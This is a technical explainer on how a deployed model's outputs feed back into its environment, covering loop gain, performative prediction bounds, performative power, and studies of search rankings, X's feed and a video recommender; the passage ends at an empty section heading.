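# Measuring how strongly a deployed AI model's outputs feed back into its own environment

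## Feedback loops and what their gain means

Many deployed AI models change the environment their inputs come from. People click on what a search engine shows them, and text from language models appears on web pages that later models train on. A feedback loop exists when a model's outputs change its environment in a way that changes the model's later inputs, training data or outputs. The strength of a loop is its gain, g, which is how much a one-unit change in one round's output changes the next round's output. A round is one full trip around the loop, from output to environment and back to output.

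*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives a deliberately simple example. A search engine trains a classifier to recognise results that people looking for news would want. In the historical data, such results have a high click-through rate (the share of people who click on a result after seeing it), so the classifier learns to treat clicks as a sign of news. The engine then starts to feature the results with high scores. Featured results get more clicks because they are placed better on the page, the extra clicks raise their scores, and the higher scores keep them featured. A recipe page that gets unusually many clicks by chance could end up classified as news this way. The classifier's parameters haven't changed, but it has caused part of the change in click rates.

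### From one round to many

Take one page, and let x(t) be how far its score in round t lies above its usual level. Suppose an outside event, say an election, adds the same amount u to the score in every round. If the loop is linear, then

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

Starting from x(0) = 0, the score is u above its usual level after one round, u + gu after two, and u + gu + g²u after three. After n rounds the sum is u(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g). For g between −1 and 1, gⁿ shrinks towards zero and the score settles at u/(1 − g) above its usual level. The first effect of the push was u, so the eventual effect is larger or smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − g), which is the loop's total amplification.

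| Gain g | Total amplification | Rounds until the effect is within 5% of its final size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 59 |

Total amplification rises steeply as g approaches 1. An error of 0.05 in either direction barely changes it when g is 0.2, but when g is 0.9, the same error leaves it anywhere between about 7 and 20. Climate scientists are familiar with this problem because they use the same formula for the warming that follows a change in radiation. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) describes the argument that symmetric uncertainty about the feedback factor produces skewed uncertainty about the response, and warns that it holds only where the response is essentially linear.

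A gain can also be negative. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, uses traffic forecasts as its example. A service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. With g = −0.5 and a constant push of 1, the output goes 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, settling at two thirds, so the loop cancels a third of the push. At g = −1 the output alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and below −1 the swings keep growing.

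When g is above 1, the output never settles, which is called runaway. At g = 1.2, a constant push of 1 per round produces an output of 7.4 after five rounds and 187 after twenty. The formula 1/(1 − g) would give −5 here, which is meaningless because the underlying series no longer converges. In practice, some limit ends the growth (a click-through rate can't exceed 100%). Pagan, Baumann and colleagues point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) that such saturation can stabilise a loop that would grow without limit if it were linear. A measured g is therefore best read as a slope around the current operating point. The same system may have a different gain elsewhere, and where several loops interact, the condition for runaway depends on all of them together.

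The same recursion describes repeated retraining. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Under squared loss, each retrained model equals a stable signal, such as video quality, plus g times the current model. When g has an absolute value below 1, the models converge to the stable signal multiplied by 1/(1 − g).

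### Gain as a product of links

The output changes behaviour, behaviour changes the data, and the data change the next output. Each of these steps has its own gain, and the loop's gain, g, is their product. Suppose that one extra point of score from the news classifier brings a page 4 more clicks per thousand views, the logging system discards a quarter of those clicks as accidental, and the classifier adds 0.1 points for each recorded click per thousand. Then g = 4 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. Halving the gain of any one step would halve g, and setting it to zero would open the loop.

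Wager and colleagues write the gain more compactly as w·γ, where γ is how much the model's input features shift per unit of published prediction, and w is the weights the model gives those features. With several features, the gain is a sum of products, one for each feature, and a negative product can cancel a positive one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same rule to AI systems that help to improve AI. It expresses each link in a loop as an elasticity (the percentage change in one quantity per one percent change in another), multiplies the elasticities along each loop, and adds the results for separate loops.

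A loop's gain is the product of its links, so one link near zero keeps the whole gain near zero unless another is large enough to make up for it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that scored each student's chance of graduating on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools got no guidelines on how to act on the scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the scores sorted students well by their risk of dropping out. They estimated a small effect on graduation and could not rule out that there was none. Better predictions would have done little to strengthen this loop, because the link from output to behaviour was so weak. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* gives a similar philosophical account, in which a prediction fulfils itself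 only if people find it credible, they act on it, the patient's situation is sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome then comes about.

The loop can also break late in the chain. A chatbot might change many people's minds on some question and still have a gain of zero, if no trace of the change reaches its later inputs or its successors' training data. Its single-pass influence, meaning how much its outputs change people or data once, would still be large.

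### Where the loop runs

The last link, from data to the next output, can work through the model's inputs or through its training. In a serving loop, the parameters stay fixed and only the inputs change, as with the news classifier. Serving loops run very fast in language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent acts, then adds the result or error message to its context, the text that the same frozen model reads before its next action. A serving loop can also run through the document collections that a deployed model searches for background material. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that operators can update these collections independently of the model, so a model's own writing can come back to it without retraining.

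A retraining loop runs through the data used to train the next version. The same paper describes pipelines that log a system's outputs and users' reactions, such as ratings, and send them back to the stores from which developers draw data. One product can have both kinds of loop, and an agent may complete a round in seconds while a round of retraining can take months. With g = 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to about 3% of its original size in five rounds, which could take under a minute or several years. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long a round takes. Slow loops are also harder to notice, as Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed of production systems at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*.

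Pagan and colleagues classify loops by the part of the decision pipeline that the model's decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| Individual | What a person is really like | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded traits that the model reads | A borrower gets a loan, repays it, and has a better credit score next time |
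| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received loans |
| Outcome | The event that the model predicts | A high-risk score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

The news classifier is a feature loop. Feature loops and individual loops can close while the model's parameters stay fixed, because the altered person or record comes back as an input. An outcome loop closes only if somebody uses the altered outcome again, usually in training. Several of these loops can run at once, and some pass through more than one model. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page where one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. A change in either system alters what users click on, and therefore the data that reach the other, so an engineer who examined only one system would miss the loop.

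### Drift, accuracy and harm

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, hospital patients get older as the population ages (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025, *When Predictions Shape Reality*). By contrast, a triage model that alters when patients arrive changes its own inputs, and only this kind of change can contribute to a gain. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls change from outside causes intrinsic drift and change caused by the model performative drift, and notes that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart.

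Correlation between successive outputs doesn't establish feedback either. A page about an earthquake can score high two days in a row because the earthquake is still news, even if nobody saw the first score. Growth in the output doesn't establish feedback for a similar reason. If g is zero and the outside push rises by 10% each round, every change in the output is 1.1 times the one before, just as it would be in a runaway loop with a gain of 1.1. Hardt proves that two successive retraining steps are enough to recover the gain in a steady environment, but that the method fails once the environment changes over time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI-assisted AI research and likewise finds that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

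Gain depends on a comparison that nobody can observe directly. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between the prediction a model makes and the one it would have made if its earlier predictions had never been released. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate this difference. If a random number generator raises some scores and lowers others, the changes are unrelated to earthquakes or trends, so any systematic trace of them in the next round's scores must come from feedback. Adding such noise to live predictions is the most direct way to measure g.

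A distance between distributions can also measure, in a single number, how far a whole dataset has moved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift of the data points that would turn one distribution into the other. If every page's click-through rate rises by two percentage points, the distance is two percentage points. The distance measures the size of a change but not its cause, so estimating a gain from it also requires a comparison that isolates the model's effect.

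A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its influence, because a model can predict well in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning, where a platform finds out what people want, and steering, where it pushes them towards what it predicted. Perdomo (2025) writes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that someone looking only at the resulting data can mistake a predictor that shapes outcomes for one that is simply very good.

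*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine. More of them die, which seems to confirm the prediction, and the retrained model lowers their chance to 0%. The opposite happens with a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to the warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

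A model that loses calibration when it is deployed may be influencing its environment, though outside drift can also cause the loss. A model is calibrated when its predictions match the observed frequencies, so that events it rates at 20% happen 20% of the time. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a medical model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed the data, and so was of no use for treatment decisions.

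You can't tell from the size or sign of g whether a loop does harm. Pagan and colleagues cite a paper that describes as "negative" a loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so increases reoffending. "Negative" there means bad, but the loop's gain is positive. Pagan and colleagues also simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users who got no recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The second group fell from 504 members to 89 within 10,000 steps. In another run, the system began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new evidence of what those users liked, and after 50,000 steps the loop had almost entirely removed the bias.

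## Sensitivity: how strongly data respond to a deployed model

In a retraining loop, the deployed model changes the data, and the changed data lead to a different model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) puts an upper bound on the strength of each effect. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound on the loop's gain. The paper founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed.

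### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map, D, gives the distribution of data that deploying each possible model would produce. If a bank scores loan applicants with model θ, D(θ) describes the financial records and repayments that the bank then sees.

The map depends only on the deployed model, so deploying the same model twice, years apart, has to produce the same data. It also leaves out how long people take to react. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation system's advice, while loan applicants may need years to learn what raises their score under a new model.

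The map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε·‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the Wasserstein distance and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the parameters θ and θ′, so changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues simulated loan applicants who alter their records to look safer. The effort this takes grows with the square of the alteration. Each record shifts by ε times the model's weights on the features that applicants can alter, and ε is larger when alterations take less effort.

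### Stable and optimal models

In repeated retraining, a developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model that best fits those data and deploys it next. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that result from its own deployment.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model gives heads a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.133. When X is 1, it gives heads a 63.3% probability, and the coin lands heads 63.3% of the time. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2. When X is 1, it gives heads a 70% probability, but the coin lands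 heads 65% of the time. Although it is miscalibrated, its mean squared error is slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232) because its predictions push the true probability further from ½, which makes the coin easier to predict.

Retraining leads at best to the stable model. To find the optimal model, a developer would need to know how the data would respond to models that nobody has deployed.

### Why the gain is at most εβ/γ

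Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three premises:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. Each dataset then has exactly one best model, and the slope of the loss grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from it.
- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or the data.
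- The sensitivity ε is below γ/β.

We can derive the ratio γ/β by comparing two models a distance m apart. If we deploy each model and retrain it on the resulting data, the two retrained models are a distance d apart.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the two datasets are at most εm apart.
2. The second retrained model is the best fit to the second dataset, so the average loss on that dataset has a slope of zero there. (The full proof also covers a best fit at the edge of the permitted range.) Now keep this model and switch to the first dataset. The data points move by at most εm on average, so the slope is now at most βεm.
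3. The best fit to the first dataset lies a distance d away. By strong convexity, the slope must therefore be at least γd.
4. Together, γd ≤ βεm, so d ≤ (εβ/γ)·m.

Retraining therefore turns a difference of m into one of at most εβ/γ times m, so the gain is at most εβ/γ in size. The factor ε bounds the effect of the model on the data, and β/γ bounds the effect of the data on the next model. If the product εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and after t rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times its initial value. Stable and optimal models are also close together when ε is small compared with γ.

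Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one premise is dropped. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y equals εθ. Because this loss has no curvature, any nonzero y makes the best θ either −1 or 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, even if ε is 0.001. When ε is at or above γ/β, failure is possible but not certain.

### The Gaussian example

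In one simple case the gain equals its bound. Let the model be a single number θ that predicts data with the distribution N(μ + εθ, σ²), and let the loss be half the squared error. Then β and γ are both 1. The best fit to any dataset is its mean, so

θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t)

This is the linear loop from the previous section, with g = ε and a constant push of μ. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, repeated retraining from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The total amplification is 2, so the stable model is twice what it would be without feedback. It is also the optimal model, because here deployment shifts the mean of the data but can't reduce their spread.

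The spread σ² has no effect on the gain, but it affects the precision of the estimate when each round uses a limited sample. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) derives confidence intervals for retrained models and shows that the uncertainty in each round includes uncertainty from earlier rounds. In the Gaussian example, the variance of the estimate tends to 1/(1 − ε²) times its single-round value, which is a third higher at ε = 0.5 and about five times as high at ε = 0.9.

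### How much data a guarantee needs

Feedback also makes it harder to state how uncertain a prediction is. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee normally requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, but deployment can change that distribution. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines when the guarantee can hold for the data that a stable model produces. It measures the sensitivity, L, in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

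Once L reaches 1, no procedure can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every environment with that sensitivity, however much data it has. The proof uses two environments with a yes-or-no outcome, in which the model predicts the probability of a yes. In the first, the true probability is the prediction plus a small amount e, capped at 1 − e. In the second, it is the prediction minus e, with a floor of e. Retraining drives the first environment to almost certain yes and the second to almost certain no, so an informative set with coverage has to be "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. But for any given prediction, the two true probabilities differ by at most 2e, and for any sample size, e can be so small that nobody could tell from the data which environment they were in.

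When L is below 1, guarantees are possible but require more data. If two environments differ by δ at every prediction, their stable models differ by δ/(1 − L). A developer therefore has to estimate the environment 1/(1 − L) times more precisely than if L were 0 to be equally sure of where retraining will end. Because statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)².

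| L | 1/(1 − L) | Data needed, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 times |

Mahrous and Di Pietro checked this in simulations with L between 0 and 0.7. The smallest sample that kept the shortfall in coverage below two percentage points was close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97. In a separate test on credit data with simulated applicants, the coverage of a standard method calibrated on old data fell well below its 90% target as applicants manipulated their records more. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage near 90% but made the intervals wider.

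In their lending example, a bank lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is at or above a cut-off. Receiving a loan changes a person's probability of default by λ. If the bank moves its cut-off slightly, only the applicants between the old and new cut-offs are treated differently, so the change in the data is at most λ times their share of all applicants. That share is at most B times the distance the cut-off moved, where B is the highest density of applicants at any score, so L = λB. If a loan changes the default probability by 0.1 and the highest density is 2, then L is 0.2.

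This L describes only the model's effect on the data. If the bank never used the new repayment records to set its cut-off, the gain would be zero whatever the value of L.

### What sensitivity leaves out

Sensitivity is based on a distance, which has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a loop that reinforces a push from one that counteracts it. If the coefficient on θ in the Gaussian example is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the sensitivity is still 0.5, but the loop counteracts the push, as with the traffic forecasts in the previous section. It cancels a third of the push instead of doubling it.

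Sensitivity also depends on the parameter's units. Suppose someone records the Gaussian model's parameter in hundredths, so that a prediction of 2 is stored as 200. A one-unit change in the parameter now moves the data by 0.005, so ε falls from 0.5 to 0.005, although the loop is the same. β becomes 0.01 and γ becomes 0.0001, so εβ/γ is still 0.5. Without β and γ, ε is therefore a poor measure of a loop's strength. The threshold at L = 1 also depends on the units, and makes most sense where the model's output and the outcome share a scale, as two probabilities do.

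Sensitivity also depends on the choice of distance. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.5, the sensitivity in total variation is about 0.2 if σ is 1 and about 2 if σ is 0.1, because the same small shift changes a narrow distribution much more than a wide one. The retraining gain is 0.5 in both cases. In the Gaussian simulations by Mahrous and Di Pietro, L is in fact the coefficient on θ, which is the gain. Their fitted curve is therefore evidence that the need for data grows with the gain, and total-variation sensitivity may be a poor substitute for the gain.

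Because ε must hold for every pair of models, it can also be far too pessimistic. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues based their credit simulation on records of 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten features. The loss had a γ of about 0.054 and a β of at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the ε values they tried, only 0.01 was below that limit. They also tested a variant that takes one small training step per deployment instead of retraining fully. No ε they tried met this variant's theoretical condition, yet the models still converged when ε was small.

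Hardly anyone has measured ε in a real deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the resulting data. Such a record would cover only the deployed models, would be tied to one model architecture, and could be expensive or unethical to collect. Most experiments instead take a fixed real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond, so the researchers choose ε themselves.

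Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments before a full launch. A pilot can show that sensitivity is at least as large as the biggest response observed, but it can't rule out a larger response to some untested model. A short pilot can also miss slow reactions. If only a fifth of the people in the Gaussian example react in each round, a one-unit change in the model moves the mean by 0.1 in the first round and eventually by 0.5.

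### Using a local slope instead

To predict the effect of the next small change, a developer needs the gain g near the model now in use. If μ + εθ in the Gaussian example is replaced with any smooth curve m(θ), the gain at the stable model is the slope of m(θ) there, while ε is its steepest slope anywhere. Unlike ε, the local slope keeps its sign, so 1/(1 − g) gives the right total amplification for small disturbances.

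In the bank example, the two numbers can be far apart. Suppose again that λ is 0.1, and that the density of applicants is 2 near the current cut-off but 12 at some much lower score where applicants bunch. Then L is 1.2, which is above the threshold for guarantees, while the response to small moves of the current cut-off is 0.2.

The local slope can't guarantee stability under large disturbances. Suppose the response curve gives the next model as 0.2θ when θ is below 1, 0.2 + 2(θ − 1) when θ is between 1 and 3, and 4.2 + 0.2(θ − 3) above that. There are stable models at 0 and 4.5, both with a local gain of 0.2, and an unstable resting point at 1.8. If an outside event pushes the model from 0 to 1.7, retraining gives 1.6, 1.4, 1.0, 0.2 and so on towards 0. A push to 1.9 gives 2.0, 2.2, 2.6, 3.4 and so on towards 4.5. Measurements near 0 would not reveal this risk, but an ε of 2 shows that the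 theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

For most deployed systems, a local slope, reported with the range of changes tested, seems more useful than a guess at ε. Mahrous and Di Pietro name more local versions of sensitivity as a natural next step.

### When the premises fail

New theory still often starts from the original premises, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) does for cases where some outcomes go unrecorded. Real systems often violate these premises. For example, the data can jump when an institution acts only if a prediction crosses a cut-off. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is at most ½ and 0 when θ is higher. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. There is also no finite ε, because even an arbitrarily small step across ½ moves the data by a full unit. The bank's cut-off avoids this problem because moving it slightly affects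 only a few applicants.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gets around such jumps by having the developer keep the models from successive rounds and pick one at random for each prediction. The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The mixture is then approximately stable, meaning that no single model would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces. This holds for any distribution map. In the example with the jump, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round produces models that approach the optimal value, ½.

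Without randomisation, the problem is much harder. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable single model can be PPAD-hard when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1. No fast general method is known for PPAD-hard problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game.

A model can be stable in this wider sense even when the feedback loop is strong. Farina and Perdomo's guarantees assume bounded losses and, for the standard training methods, models that stay within a limited range. In the Gaussian example with μ = 1 and ε = 1.2, retraining on all past data still pushes the model upwards, though more slowly, until it reaches the top of the range. It is stable there only because the data lie even higher and no permitted model fits them better.

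Neural networks violate a different assumption, that the loss is convex in the model's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution map depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss has to be convex only in the predictions. Squared error meets this condition for any network. The change is also more realistic, since most people see a system's predictions and not its parameters, and two networks that give the same answers should have the same effect. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity through the difference between prediction errors on the data that two models induce.

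A developer can also check for stability directly. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* splits the slope of the loss after deployment into two parts, one from changing the model while the data stay fixed and one from the data's response. The first part is zero when the model is stable and its parameters are not at the edge of their allowed range. A developer can compute this part from the data the current model produces, but computing the second requires knowing the distribution map. In a test on credit data with a small neural network and simulated applicants, repeated training steps brought the first part to zero even though the convergence theorem did not apply. The check can show that a loop has settled, but it doesn't measure the gain, so the next disturbance could still have a large effect.

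The same post recommends that practical research focus on cases where predictions change outcomes but not the model's input features. For instance, a school's offer of extra help can change whether a student graduates, but not the student's past grades. In such cases, the distribution map reduces to the probability of each outcome given a person's features and prediction, which developers can sometimes learn from logged predictions.

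## Influence on people in a single pass

Sensitivity is hard to measure because it covers every model a developer might deploy. It is easier to measure how far a platform could move its users by changing its algorithm once. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner named and defined this quantity in *Performative Power* (2022) with antitrust cases in mind, where regulators want to know how much influence a firm has but struggle to say which market it operates in.

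### Performative power

Performative power is the largest average change in participants that a platform can cause by changing its algorithm. As a formula,

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where the sum runs over all participants u in U.

- U is the population, such as all viewers of a video platform, and |U| is its size.
- F is the set of changes the platform could make. The supremum, "sup", picks out the change with the largest effect.
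- z(u) is the outcome for participant u under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is the outcome if the platform makes change f.
- dist is the distance between the two outcomes, for instance the difference in minutes watched.
- E is an average over chance, since the same person might behave differently on another day.

Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of news a day. Under ranking A they would watch 15, 20 and 20 minutes, an average change of 5 minutes. Under ranking B they would watch 12, 22 and 32 minutes, an average change of 2. If A and B are the only options, P is 5 minutes, the larger of the two averages. The group's mean viewing time falls by only 1.7 minutes under A, because one viewer's increase partly offsets another's decrease. Most experiments compare group means and try only a few of the possible changes, so they give a lower bound on P.

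The value of P depends heavily on the choice of outcome, z, which might be the time viewers spend on one genre or the length or topic of the videos that creators upload. It also depends on when the investigator measures z after the platform makes its change at one fixed moment. After a day the change may have affected only clicks, while after a year it may also have altered habits and the supply of videos. A value of P therefore means little unless it is reported with the outcome, the set of changes and the date of measurement.

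Performative power measures total influence for a given set of changes, whereas sensitivity bounds influence per unit of change in the model. Performative power also includes influence that a firm has but may never use, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out. A firm with little performative power gains little from steering people and might as well fit its model to the data it already has. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues found that personalisation increases a firm's power and that competition between two interchangeable services can reduce it to zero. But many firms with little power each can have a lot together, so measuring one firm at a time can miss the combined influence of several similar systems.

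### Clicks on search results

Any study of how position affects clicks gives a lower bound on performative power, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect another's clicks. Hardt and colleagues used an existing estimate that moving a search advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, which is 21% of the second slot's average click rate.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment without help from the search engines. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. For each new query, the extension chose at random between the normal page and several altered ones, some with two results swapped and others with advertisements or shopping boxes hidden. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers produced 56,971 clicks,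 of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Almost 99% were on Google.

| Change on Google | Effect on the result that moved down |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | Click rate falls from 43% to 24% |
| First result moved down two places | Click rate falls by 27 percentage points |
| Second result moved down one place | Loses 39% of its clicks |
| First result moved down one place, with advertisements and boxes added above | Loses 66% of its clicks |

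The last row covers only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension couldn't add content, so the researchers measured the effect of adding boxes and advertisements by hiding the ones already there.

The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, in the case that led it to fine Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches.

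Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a hypothetical website to show how influence over clicks becomes power over another business. The site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those come while it is among the top two results. If rearranging the results removes 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Even this one-way influence is a product of several factors, and it would shrink if the site got a larger share of its visitors from elsewhere.

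### Political content on X

Audits of social media often compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. A common measure is the amplification ratio, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes as the relative likelihood that people see a set of posts in the algorithmic feed. This ratio measures what the platform displays, whether or not people respond, and is separate from a loop's total amplification.

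Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured both what the feeds showed users and how users responded. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of X's two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. In feeds collected from some participants, conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear under the algorithm, an amplification ratio of 1.2. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear, and posts from news organisations were 58% less likely.

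About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Switching them to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, it made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. It did not measurably change party identification or hostility between the parties.

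Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had started on the algorithmic feed held much the same views after seven weeks without it. This may be because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so differences in personality could also contribute.

### Why influence is only one link

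A large influence on people does not imply a large gain. The argument has three premises:

1. The gain of a loop with a single path is the product of its links. When the path runs through people, the output changes what they do, the system records that change, and the record alters the next output.
2. Performative power concerns only the first link. The formula compares participants with and without a change to the algorithm, and has no term for what the platform does with their data afterwards.
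3. The strength of the other two links depends on logging and training, which a platform can alter without changing what users see today.

So the same performative power is compatible with a gain of 0, 0.5 or 2. The third premise is the most open to dispute, because platforms with a lot of influence also tend to collect a lot of data and learn from it. High performative power may therefore be a useful warning sign, but it can't replace measuring the other links, since a firm could stop training on clicks and keep all its influence over what people click.

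If a platform's power P is zero, it can't change any of the behaviour its system reads, so no feedback loop can run through that behaviour. A positive P is harder to use, because it gives the size of an effect without its direction and isn't expressed per unit of output. The first link of a gain requires a signed effect divided by the size of the change that caused it, such as a loss of 19 percentage points in click rate for a drop of one place.

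The search extension is an extreme case of influence without feedback. It moved nearly half of the top result's clicks, but its gain was zero because it arranged results at random and never used the clicks to choose another arrangement. A ranking system that learned from raw clicks could have turned the same influence into a strong feedback loop. In every arrangement that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the first result got the most clicks, so the clicks would have seemed to confirm whichever of these orders was shown.

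A much smaller intervention had lasting effects on one of China's largest short-video platforms, where the recommender learned from users' responses. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the scores of these videos for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended once a user had received one of the videos, and a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group received at least one of the bedtime videos.

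Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. On their account, the reminders produced responses that the recommender would not otherwise have received, and it then recommended more of the same kind of content. The later shift in recommendations towards related videos is better evidence that these responses affected the recommender than the persistence alone, because users could have acquired a taste for celebrities and sought them out.

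These percentages measure use, whereas a gain is the change in one round's recommendations per unit of change in the previous round's. Suppose a one-point increase in a video's score adds ten minutes of viewing on one platform and one minute on another. The first platform discards its viewing data, while the second raises the next score by 0.5 points for each extra minute. The first platform has ten times the influence on viewing but a gain of 0, while the second has a gain of 0.5.

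A return link doesn't require a model that learns. In the X experiment, people who had moved to the algorithmic feed started to follow more conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in what these people's chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, an increase of 60%. The algorithm had changed which accounts people chose to follow, and so influenced a feed that doesn't rank posts by predicted interest.

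These 9 points are for posts by conservative accounts, while the 2.9-point increase under the algorithm is for posts with conservative content, so dividing the first by the second does not give a valid gain of 3. Seven weeks of scrolling also contain many rounds rather than a single pass, and only 599 participants supplied feed data at the end.

### What short experiments miss

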